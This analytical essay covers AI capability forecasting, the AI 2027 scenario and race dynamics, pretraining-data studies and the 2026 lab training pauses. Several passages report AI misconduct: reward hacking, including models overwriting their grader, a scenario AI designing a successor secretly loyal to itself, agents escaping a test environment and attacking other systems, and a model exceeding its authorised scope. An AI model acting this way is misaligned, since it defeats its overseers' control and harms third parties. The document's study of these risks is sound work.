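Scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, made a similar jump. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10 per cent on the hardest tier. The company's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88 per cent.

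Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many such tests into one number, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It later dated the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

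Epoch's two trend lines also show a small jump. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for the older models is at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace and is much smaller than the jumps on individual tests.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Most of the contrast comes from how test scores work. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top:

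*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))*

Here *x* is a model's position on the index, and *m* is the position at which a model gets half the answers right. The scale, *s*, is in index points, and a smaller value makes the curve steeper. If *s* is 3, a value chosen only for illustration, a score of 5 per cent lies 3 × ln 19, or about 8.8 points, below *m*, and a score of 95 per cent lies the same distance above it. A model therefore has to gain about 17.7 points to go from 5 to 95 per cent, which takes about 14 months at 15 points a year.

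On the same curve, the score takes nearly six months, or 7 index points, to rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and hardly anyone would notice. In the next seven months it rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Somebody who followed only this test would report a breakthrough, although the index rose at the same speed throughout.

The FrontierMath results fit this fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5, at 150 on the index, scored just under 10 per cent and Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, scored 88 per cent, which implies a scale of slightly less than 3. A curve through those two points would give GPT-5.5, at 158.7, about 67 per cent, but it scored about 75 per cent.

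ARC-AGI-3 fits less well. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent, is at 155 on the index, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent, at 166. With a scale of 3, that rise in score would take 17.4 index points, but the models are only 11 apart. Either this test has a much steeper curve, with a scale of about 1.9, or Astra improved more at this kind of puzzle than at most other things.

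The second possibility shows a weakness of the index as evidence for smooth progress, because an average over many tests hides a jump in any one skill. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 64.9 per cent at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for the previous version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the same upgrade raised the score on a software engineering test only from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent. The upgrade might therefore seem like a jump to a robot manufacturer but not to a software company.

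Even the index may now be rising faster. Claude Fable 5.2 is at 174 on Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data. Epoch's trend, fitted to leading models up to June, gives 168 for 12 November, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next leading model. The new score is about five months ahead of the trend and only just inside the range. Recalculation may explain some of the difference, because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds tests and models. GPT-4, for example, is at 122 in Globaia's copy and 126 in Epoch's earlier table.

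### The same model with two scores

A model's score can also jump when only its harness changes. The harness is the software that manages the model's memory and passes its moves to the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, from a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day.

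Those 37 percentage points are a real gain, since anyone who uses Astra with the better memory gets a more capable system. But a chart that switched from one harness to the other would show a sudden advance in AI, even though nobody had made such an advance that day.

Some harnesses contain more human ingenuity than others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 63.1 per cent on the public practice games, which one developer reported in May with a purpose-built system. Three days earlier, the foundation had entered a general-purpose harness that scored 5.2 per cent. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that its designers had made by hand for a game they knew. It scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Scenario authors who use a score as a milestone should therefore name the harness and the set of problems.

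### Sudden effects on society

Capability can also grow steadily while its effects on society appear suddenly or barely appear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That is more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws without human help. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August.

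Epoch's polls from June and September, however, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Companies may have repaired the flaws before criminals used them, or attacks may take longer to reach ordinary people. Even the preprint figure could overstate how fast mathematicians' work changed, because they may have become more willing to admit that they use AI.

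A scenario that goes directly from a benchmark score to unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks skips at least one uncertain step. Solar modellers treated cost and deployment as separate quantities, which made it possible to see later that they had been wrong about both. AI scenarios could likewise treat benchmark scores, capability and effects as separate quantities.

### Whether the trend could break again

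By Epoch's figures, reasoning models more than doubled the pace of progress on AI benchmarks. A forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier trend when these models would arrive, and another new method could change the pace again.

Automated research could also break the trend, and some evidence suggests that it has begun to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's version of the index, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident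 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

If better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, the pace could keep rising. Globaia reports that if this is happening, a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to five years' worth of progress in 2027. If the acceleration was a one-time jump and the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth. METR's data aren't yet enough to determine which is happening.

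A forecaster's conclusion also depends on which data they can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that data from public models alone could fit a single step up with no change in the underlying rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

The acceleration may well be smaller than METR's figure. That figure fell to 1.4 times when METR added models from other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a similar warning about the 2024 change. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, but all three consisted largely of mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allows a model only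 five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Research may also have bottlenecks that coding systems don't remove. Thomas Kwa of METR, whose colleagues partly disagree with him, argues that faster coding has a limited effect if researchers still need the same time for everything else. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole week's work takes 55 per cent of the time, a speed-up of about 1.8. If coding took no time, the speed-up would be 2. That limit rises only if AI also takes over choosing experiments and interpreting results.

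The evidence favours treating a further break as a serious possibility, but not as the only plausible future. Solar modellers assumed limits they couldn't locate, and their projections all erred in the same direction. AI forecasters who expect a bottleneck should therefore say what it is and when it should start to show in the data. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, although it said it wasn't confident about this.

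### Branch points and separate cases

None of these sources proposes a format for AI scenarios, so this suggestion is an inference from both fields. Writers could build a scenario around a branch point, a stated observation after which the scenario splits into different paths. Starting from 174 in November 2026, the index would reach 180 a year later at the pace of the older models, 188 at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and 203 at the 29 points a year that METR measured at Anthropic.

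It is better to define the branches by the index than by a single test. On a new test with a scale of 3, where a model at 190 on the index gets half the answers right, the three branches would score about 3, 34 and 99 per cent. A moderate disagreement about pace would then look like a disagreement about whether AI could do the task at all. Scenarios could still include a particular skill, such as controlling a robot, if a jump in it would change the story.

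The rule for changing branches has to allow for chance. Epoch lists 13 leading reasoning models over 21 months, or about seven a year. If each has a 5 per cent chance of landing above the prediction range by luck, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 30 per cent. Requiring two leading models in a row to land above the range cuts that chance to about 2 per cent, but it means waiting for the second model. If the loop is fast enough, that delay could be harmful, so a government might start preparing at the first alarm and act at the second.

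More extreme cases need to be shown separately, like the IPCC's dashed line for sea level. The Centre for Future Generations left a sudden take-off out of its parameters. Scenario writers could publish one beside the central scenarios as a stress case, label it unlikely, and list the events that would have to come first.

An unlikely case in AI may not stay unlikely for long. In August 2026 even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a less than 4 per cent chance of progress as fast as METR went on to report in November. METR may turn out to be wrong, but authors who had treated that pace separately as a remote possibility would have needed to reconsider within three months.

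## AI 2027 and its readers, human and machine

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had thought that pace so unlikely, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario it published on 3 April 2025. The scenario describes how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might automate its own research and build AI systems far more capable than people. In one of its two endings the systems kill everyone, and in the other people keep control and the future goes very well. JD Vance, the American vice-president, read it within weeks, and AI companies may since have trained language models on it. People who read the scenario and models trained on it could both affect whether it comes true.

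### Best guesses, one period at a time

*AI 2027* resembles a climate storyline, but it is a forecast as well as a scenario, because Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and say their goal is predictive accuracy.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. For the early periods, trends such as the growth in computing power could be extrapolated. In the scenario, the first big system from the fictional company OpenBrain takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4.

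Trends were less help with 2027, when events in the story speed up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the journalist Jasmine Sun that the team would stop at this point and run wargames, in which people play governments and companies and decide what each does next (Sun, 2025, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*). The team ran about 25 of these.

In one wargame, players asked their AI systems to invent a reliable lie detector. This made a treaty between two governments possible, because each could test the other's leaders every day for plans to break it. The president in the game also tested his own officials for loyalty, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't thought of any of this before the game. The game is a good argument for using wargames to generate ideas, but it doesn't show how likely those ideas are.

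More than 100 people, including think-tank staff and congressional aides, commented on a December 2024 draft, but the politics remained mostly guesswork. In one early draft California passed SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful AI models, and the team had to change the story when the bill failed. In the finished version the vice-president wins the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo says readers shouldn't read much into it. SSP2 can still be useful if its population projection is off by a few per cent, but one wrong guess about an election could change everything that follows it in AI 2027.

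The AI 2027 team finished the catastrophic "race" ending first, without aiming for any particular result. They wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards, from roughly the same premises, because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. So the two endings don't have equal standing as forecasts. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the whole text to make it more entertaining.

Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of AI 2027 happening exactly as written is extremely small, much as Dessai and Hulme said of any single climate scenario. If a story has twenty turning points, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going as written, the whole story has about a 1 per cent chance. Kokotajlo still expects events to broadly resemble the scenario.

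The title caused a separate misunderstanding, because readers can't tell from it whether 2027 is the forecast's most likely year or its median. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, 10 per cent in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent.

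### What Vance's remark proves

The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed both Kokotajlo (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025) and Vance in May 2025. Vance told Douthat he was worried about AI and had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". In *AI #117*, the blogger thezvi took this as a reason to write essays, since someone like Vance might read them.

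Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might carry on, and that Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The interview is good evidence that Vance read the scenario but poor evidence of how it affected him. It may have made him more afraid of China, or persuaded him to take the idea of a pause seriously, since he didn't dismiss it. He may also have held both views already. Showing an effect would require a decision that Vance or his staff explained by referring to the scenario, or a clear change in his views after April 2025, and the interview contains neither.

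His argument about China was older than the scenario. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, traces it to 2017, when China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg made it to the Senate in 2018. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the Biden administration had restricted chip exports to China and Donald Trump had returned to office. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

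Some of the better-documented effects are much smaller. Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, says in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that AI 2027 discouraged a friend in AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, saying it can help readers notice important questions.

### How a race story could start a race

Critics of the race story can argue that it is false now but will become true if enough people believe it. The Transformer article quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has a forthcoming paper with the article's author, calling the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article adds that this fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

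An invented example shows how this could happen even if neither government wants a race. Give each government 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let *q* be the chance, as one government sees it, that the other will race. Its expected scores are:

*hold back: 4(1 − q)*

*race: 3(1 − q) + q*

Holding back is better when *q* is below one half. At 40 per cent, holding back scores 2.4 and racing scores 2.2, but at 60 per cent, holding back scores 1.6 and racing scores 1.8. A scenario that raised both governments' estimates of *q* from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore start a race that neither wanted, much as a forecast of a bank run can cause one.

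This depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, each government would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, and no story could make things worse. So anyone who blames the race story has to believe that governments prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Vance's answer fits that belief fairly well, since he objected that China might not pause too. But one interview isn't enough to establish what a government wants, and an official who hoped to win would also have a reason to give that answer.

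Transformer also has evidence that many Americans overestimate *q*. China's main plan for AI in the economy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a serious state project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A secret project could still exist, and several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. But the public evidence fits a country trying to use AI widely better than one racing to build superintelligence.

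In *AI 2027*, Chinese developers combine behind one leading company and compete closely with OpenBrain. The hopeful ending may provoke a reader in Beijing more than the other one. In it, as Reboot's hosts point out, the Chinese Communist Party gives in to pro-democracy protests, and America effectively controls the world government that emerges. A Chinese official who took the scenario seriously could conclude that losing the race would end the party's rule even if the technology were safe.

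Some evidence suggests that American talk of an AI race affects debate in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the new American AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safeguards. But the participant was responding to a government document, and a government's declared policy should carry more weight than AI 2027, a story by five private authors.

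Much of the race talk in Washington also came from people with money at stake. A campaign financed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration and cited the competition in support of every proposal. Transformer's account of these efforts doesn't mention *AI 2027*. The scenario may have made the race more vivid to some officials, but they would still have heard the argument constantly without it.

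Writers at Lawfare, a website on national security law, reject the race metaphor itself, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. Their argument works well against a lobbyist who wants to cancel a safety rule, but less well against *AI 2027*, where a lead of a few months grows because AI systems do the research. Determining whether a lead can grow this way requires evidence about AI.

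### The authors' reply

Huang made a related complaint soon after publication. She thought AI 2027 made the future look inevitable and should have shown readers where they could change it. Its authors had stated in a footnote that they hoped the scenario would not come true.

Kokotajlo answered her online, and she summarises his reply in Reboot. The team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doubted they would influence events that much. They planned to publish recommendations later, which people would understand better once they knew where the world was heading by default. They also thought a broad public conversation was safer than asking a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes.

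The last of these points is the most persuasive. Officials and companies were already talking about a race, so silence from the AI Futures Project would mainly have kept the public out of the discussion. A story in which the race kills everyone also gives readers a strong reason not to race, so it could help prevent what it predicts rather than bring it about.

The claim of low influence is harder to accept. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards good futures. A scenario influential enough to help with that could also do some harm. Huang thinks Kokotajlo probably underrates his influence, and Vance's interview supports her, at least on readership.

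Huang's complaint about inevitability seems overstated, because which of the two endings occurs depends on a human decision. An oversight committee votes on whether to slow down, and the result is either six to four or four to six. Huang finds it bleak that two votes decide everything. But AI 2027 does present this decision as one that matters, although most readers would have no part in making it.

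### A plan instead of a prediction

AI Futures Project published its promised recommendations in July 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, as another long scenario. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander calls the scenario a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

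Semafor reports that the group wants the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research, and that AI accelerationists quickly criticised the idea. In an interview recorded that month by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo again presented Plan A as a proposal.

A plan is meant to be self-fulfilling. In the invented game, a plan that convinced each government that the other would hold back could lower *q* from 60 to 40 per cent and make restraint the better choice for both. Publishing the plan probably wouldn't be enough, since each government would also want a way to check on the other, which is why the lie detectors made such a difference in the wargame.

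The document is a recommendation, but it still contains predictions. It predicts superintelligence in 2030 without government action, and it describes its plan as "plausible enough to aim for". A reader who commented on the announcement doubted that the plan was plausible, arguing that it depends on political leaders accepting by 2028 that AI and China are one problem, when most politicians treat them as two. The commenter also thought a deal with China would be incompatible with private ownership of the AI companies, and complained that the plan leaves out a government takeover. The authors can answer these objections because they concern specific steps, which is one advantage of a detailed plan over a general call for cooperation.

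### What carbon removal did to climate targets

Plan A starts from a chosen outcome and works out a way to reach it. Climate modellers who produce low-emissions pathways similarly set a target for 2100 and use a model to find a low-cost way to meet it. Many of these pathways involved emitting more in the near term and removing carbon dioxide from the air later.

Discounting explains part of this. If a target applies only in 2100, a tonne emitted in 2025 and removed in 2080 makes little difference to whether the target is met. Suppose that avoiding the tonne today would cost $50 and removing it in 2080 would cost $300. If a model discounts future costs by 5 per cent a year, the $300 counts as only about $20, so removing the tonne later is cheaper. At 2 per cent, the $300 counts as about $100, so avoiding the emission now is cheaper. The discount rate, a technical setting, can therefore determine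 how much governments would have to do today under a given pathway.

Once carbon removal came to seem unavoidable, a government could support a 2 °C target and still find pathways that let it cut emissions slowly. It is harder to show how much any government emitted as a result. As with Vance, there is better evidence that the pathways shaped the discussion than that they changed a decision.

Race scenarios repeatedly present mutual restraint as unavailable, much as those climate pathways repeatedly presented an unproven option as available. Either assumption may be an honest judgement, but readers who meet it in every scenario can come to take it for granted.

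A simple precaution is to vary the assumption. The low CMIP7 scenarios, for instance, rely on carbon removal to different degrees. AI scenario writers could publish one scenario in which governments restrain themselves and another in which they don't, and explain what makes the difference. Huang suggested something close to this when she asked why the team hadn't held the forecast back until the recommendations were ready. Plan A needs the same treatment because it relies on an agreement that doesn't exist yet, just as the climate pathways relied on machines that didn't exist yet. Plan A could state what the two governments would need to have signed, and by when, for the plan to remain possible.

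### Language models trained on stories about AI

Unlike writing about ice sheets, writing about AI may affect how its subject behaves, because developers first train language models on enormous amounts of internet text. This stage is called pretraining. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If most stories about AI describe machines that deceive people, a model asked to play an AI assistant might imitate those machines.

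In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used a language model to write two sets of fictional documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one set, Claude often hacked its rewards, meaning that it got high scores on tasks in ways that defeated their purpose. In the other, it never did. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

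The team continued training several models on one set or the other and then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In the largest model of the main series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent after the second. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. But one model showed no increase after the first set, and the team couldn't explain why.

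More serious cheating was very rare. In a programming test, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the code that graded it in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for the model without extra documents. Realistic post-training reduced this to zero or nearly zero and removed most of the increase in deception, but slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained. Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

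In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got that text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in dangerous situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

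The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good answer and a tempting bad one. A language model wrote the questions from books, articles and interviews about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one passage of that scenario, a system called Agent-4 considers how to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. In the matching question, the model being tested chooses whether to design a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly follows the tested model's goals.

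The team invented documents about the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not about those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer before post-training.

| Text used in training | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
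| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, including on questions they didn't cover. The bad documents raised the rate by only six points, and only on questions they covered. Even that rise is hard to interpret. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 per cent. A model at 51 per cent may have learned to prefer bad behaviour, or it may just be bad at telling the answers apart.

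After post-training, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad answer 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good documents. Even the model trained on bad documents did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has seen plenty of it. But when they added bad documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted after post-training.

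### From invented documents to a published scenario

Neither experiment tested a published scenario. Tice's team used *AI 2027* as a source of questions, but their main collection of web text dates from 2024, before *AI 2027* came out. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate from 45 to 31 per cent, which suggests that real writing about AI matters. But the filter flagged about 9 per cent of all documents, and the team also removed films, news and research, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from scenarios.

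The experiments also used far more text than a single scenario contains. Most of the change that Hu and colleagues measured came within the first 59 million tokens, which is the length of roughly 1,100 scenarios of 40,000 words (about 53,000 tokens) each. The bad documents in the later experiment would fill about 100,000 such scenarios. Thousands of articles, videos and forum posts have repeated the plot of *AI 2027*, so its share of the training text is larger than one copy, but probably still tiny.

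Choosing between two written answers is also very different from taking over a company. The models in Tice and colleagues' experiment couldn't use tools or carry out long tasks, and the team could afford to train each version only once. They also left out some of the post-training methods that leading companies use. Larger models might be affected either more or less by what they read about AI. In the Anthropic experiment, the documents about reward hacking made models reason more about maximising reward, and this effect grew with model size.

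These experiments have a great advantage over research on human readers because they can test what happens without the text. A company can train two models, one with *AI 2027* and everything written about it and one without, and compare them. By contrast, nobody can find out what governments would have done if RCP8.5 had never existed. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours of computing on one advanced chip, or a little over three days on 256 of them. A full-sized model would need far more computing, but adding the text late in training would avoid most of it.

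### Filtering, adding and keeping quiet

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, was prompted by the Anthropic study and advises people to limit public discussion of AI threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. This advice comes too late for most of *AI 2027*, since films and novels have described machines turning on people for decades. It makes more sense for a detailed new method of escaping supervision, though secrecy would keep the method from officials and independent researchers as well as from models.

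Developers can also remove such text from their training data, and everyone else can still read it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, this helped, but much less than adding examples of AI behaving well. Many of those examples described an AI system that considered a harmful action and then rejected it. A model trained without any descriptions of such choices may not learn to reject the harmful option. The researchers still see a case for removing certain material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

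Adding good examples looks like the best of these options so far. It lowered the models' scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it worked almost as well when the team added a tenth as many documents at the end of pretraining. It did not prevent the known problem of models becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. A developer could also mistake good answers on a test like this for good behaviour in real work, and that mistake could be worse than the original problem.

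Kokotajlo thinks this worry points to a bigger one. He told Sun that if a company's AI would take over because it had read a story about AI taking over, the company has built it the wrong way. He compared it to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. He is right that cleaning up the training text can't make a badly understood system safe. But companies are releasing systems they don't fully understand anyway, so an inexpensive way to make them somewhat better behaved is still worth having.

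Scenario authors could help while taking little away from their readers. They could put a standard marker on their pages so that developers can easily find the text and leave it out of training data. Where they think it is plausible, they could also describe an AI system that notices a chance to deceive its developers and reports it. An author whose goal is predictive accuracy can't add such scenes just to improve the training data, but could publish them as a separate branch.

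## The AI training pauses of 2026 and the weight of a few decisions

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes governments agreeing to slow AI down. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work without waiting for such an agreement. Their pauses are a good test of the most common objection to copying climate scenarios, which is that a few organisations decide too much of what happens in AI.

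Climate scenarios mostly give world totals for population, energy and emissions, without naming the people whose choices produce them. GATE and Epoch AI's trend lines treat AI in much the same way. Such aggregate scenarios would be of little use for AI if one company could change the trend by postponing a training run.

### From August to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale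 training and evaluations continued. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic committed at once to one of them, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The other two, limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries and an understanding with governments such as China's, depended on other people. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, cautioned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

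Eight days after Amodei's call, OpenAI paused again because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company suspended training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It set teams of its own agents to attack the new defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

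The largest American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's call, there were still no new laws (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer.

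OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On 3 December the companies in the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and put minimum internal controls in place by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

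### How much the pauses slowed progress

The table gives a rough upper estimate of how much progress each pause prevented, in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It assumes the pause stopped all progress for its full length, and shows the result at the recent pace of 14 points a year and at the 29 points a year that METR measured at Anthropic.

| Pause | Length | Loss at 14 points a year | Loss at 29 points a year |
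|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, November to January | 42 days | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Nobody could see losses this small in the index. The bottom of Epoch's 90 per cent range for November was 3.5 points below the trend. The trend usually rises that much in about three months, so the whole field would have to stop for about that long before a new model fell below the range.

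Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that month, but that doesn't prove the pauses had no effect. The score might have been higher without them, and Anthropic's delay will affect only a later model.

The index follows the best model from any company, so a pause by the leader can delay it only until a rival catches up. If the leader is one month ahead and stops for six weeks, a rival reaches the same level after a month and then takes the lead, so the pause delays the index by only one month.

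Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Daniel Kokotajlo got a similar answer when he polled roughly a hundred people at a talk, some 40 per cent of them from leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own research. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* reports that the typical guess was three months, and that the audience expected the company to give up a third of this lead for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests that people in the industry expect a voluntary pause at the most important moment to last about a month.

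Amodei had hoped for a much longer delay. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. To gain even one year, every leading company would have to make nearly nine six-week delays.

Permanent safeguards could delay OpenAI more than its pauses did. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, work that used to take 100 hours would take 120, so the chips would complete about 17 per cent less work. Over a year, that is equivalent to a two-month stop. The true delay is probably smaller, because the monitoring doesn't cover everything and research depends on more than running models. But a scenario writer who looked only for announced pauses would miss this delay.

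### What evidence could show a real delay

Only Anthropic knew the date it had planned to begin pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders cannot check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume.

The best public evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

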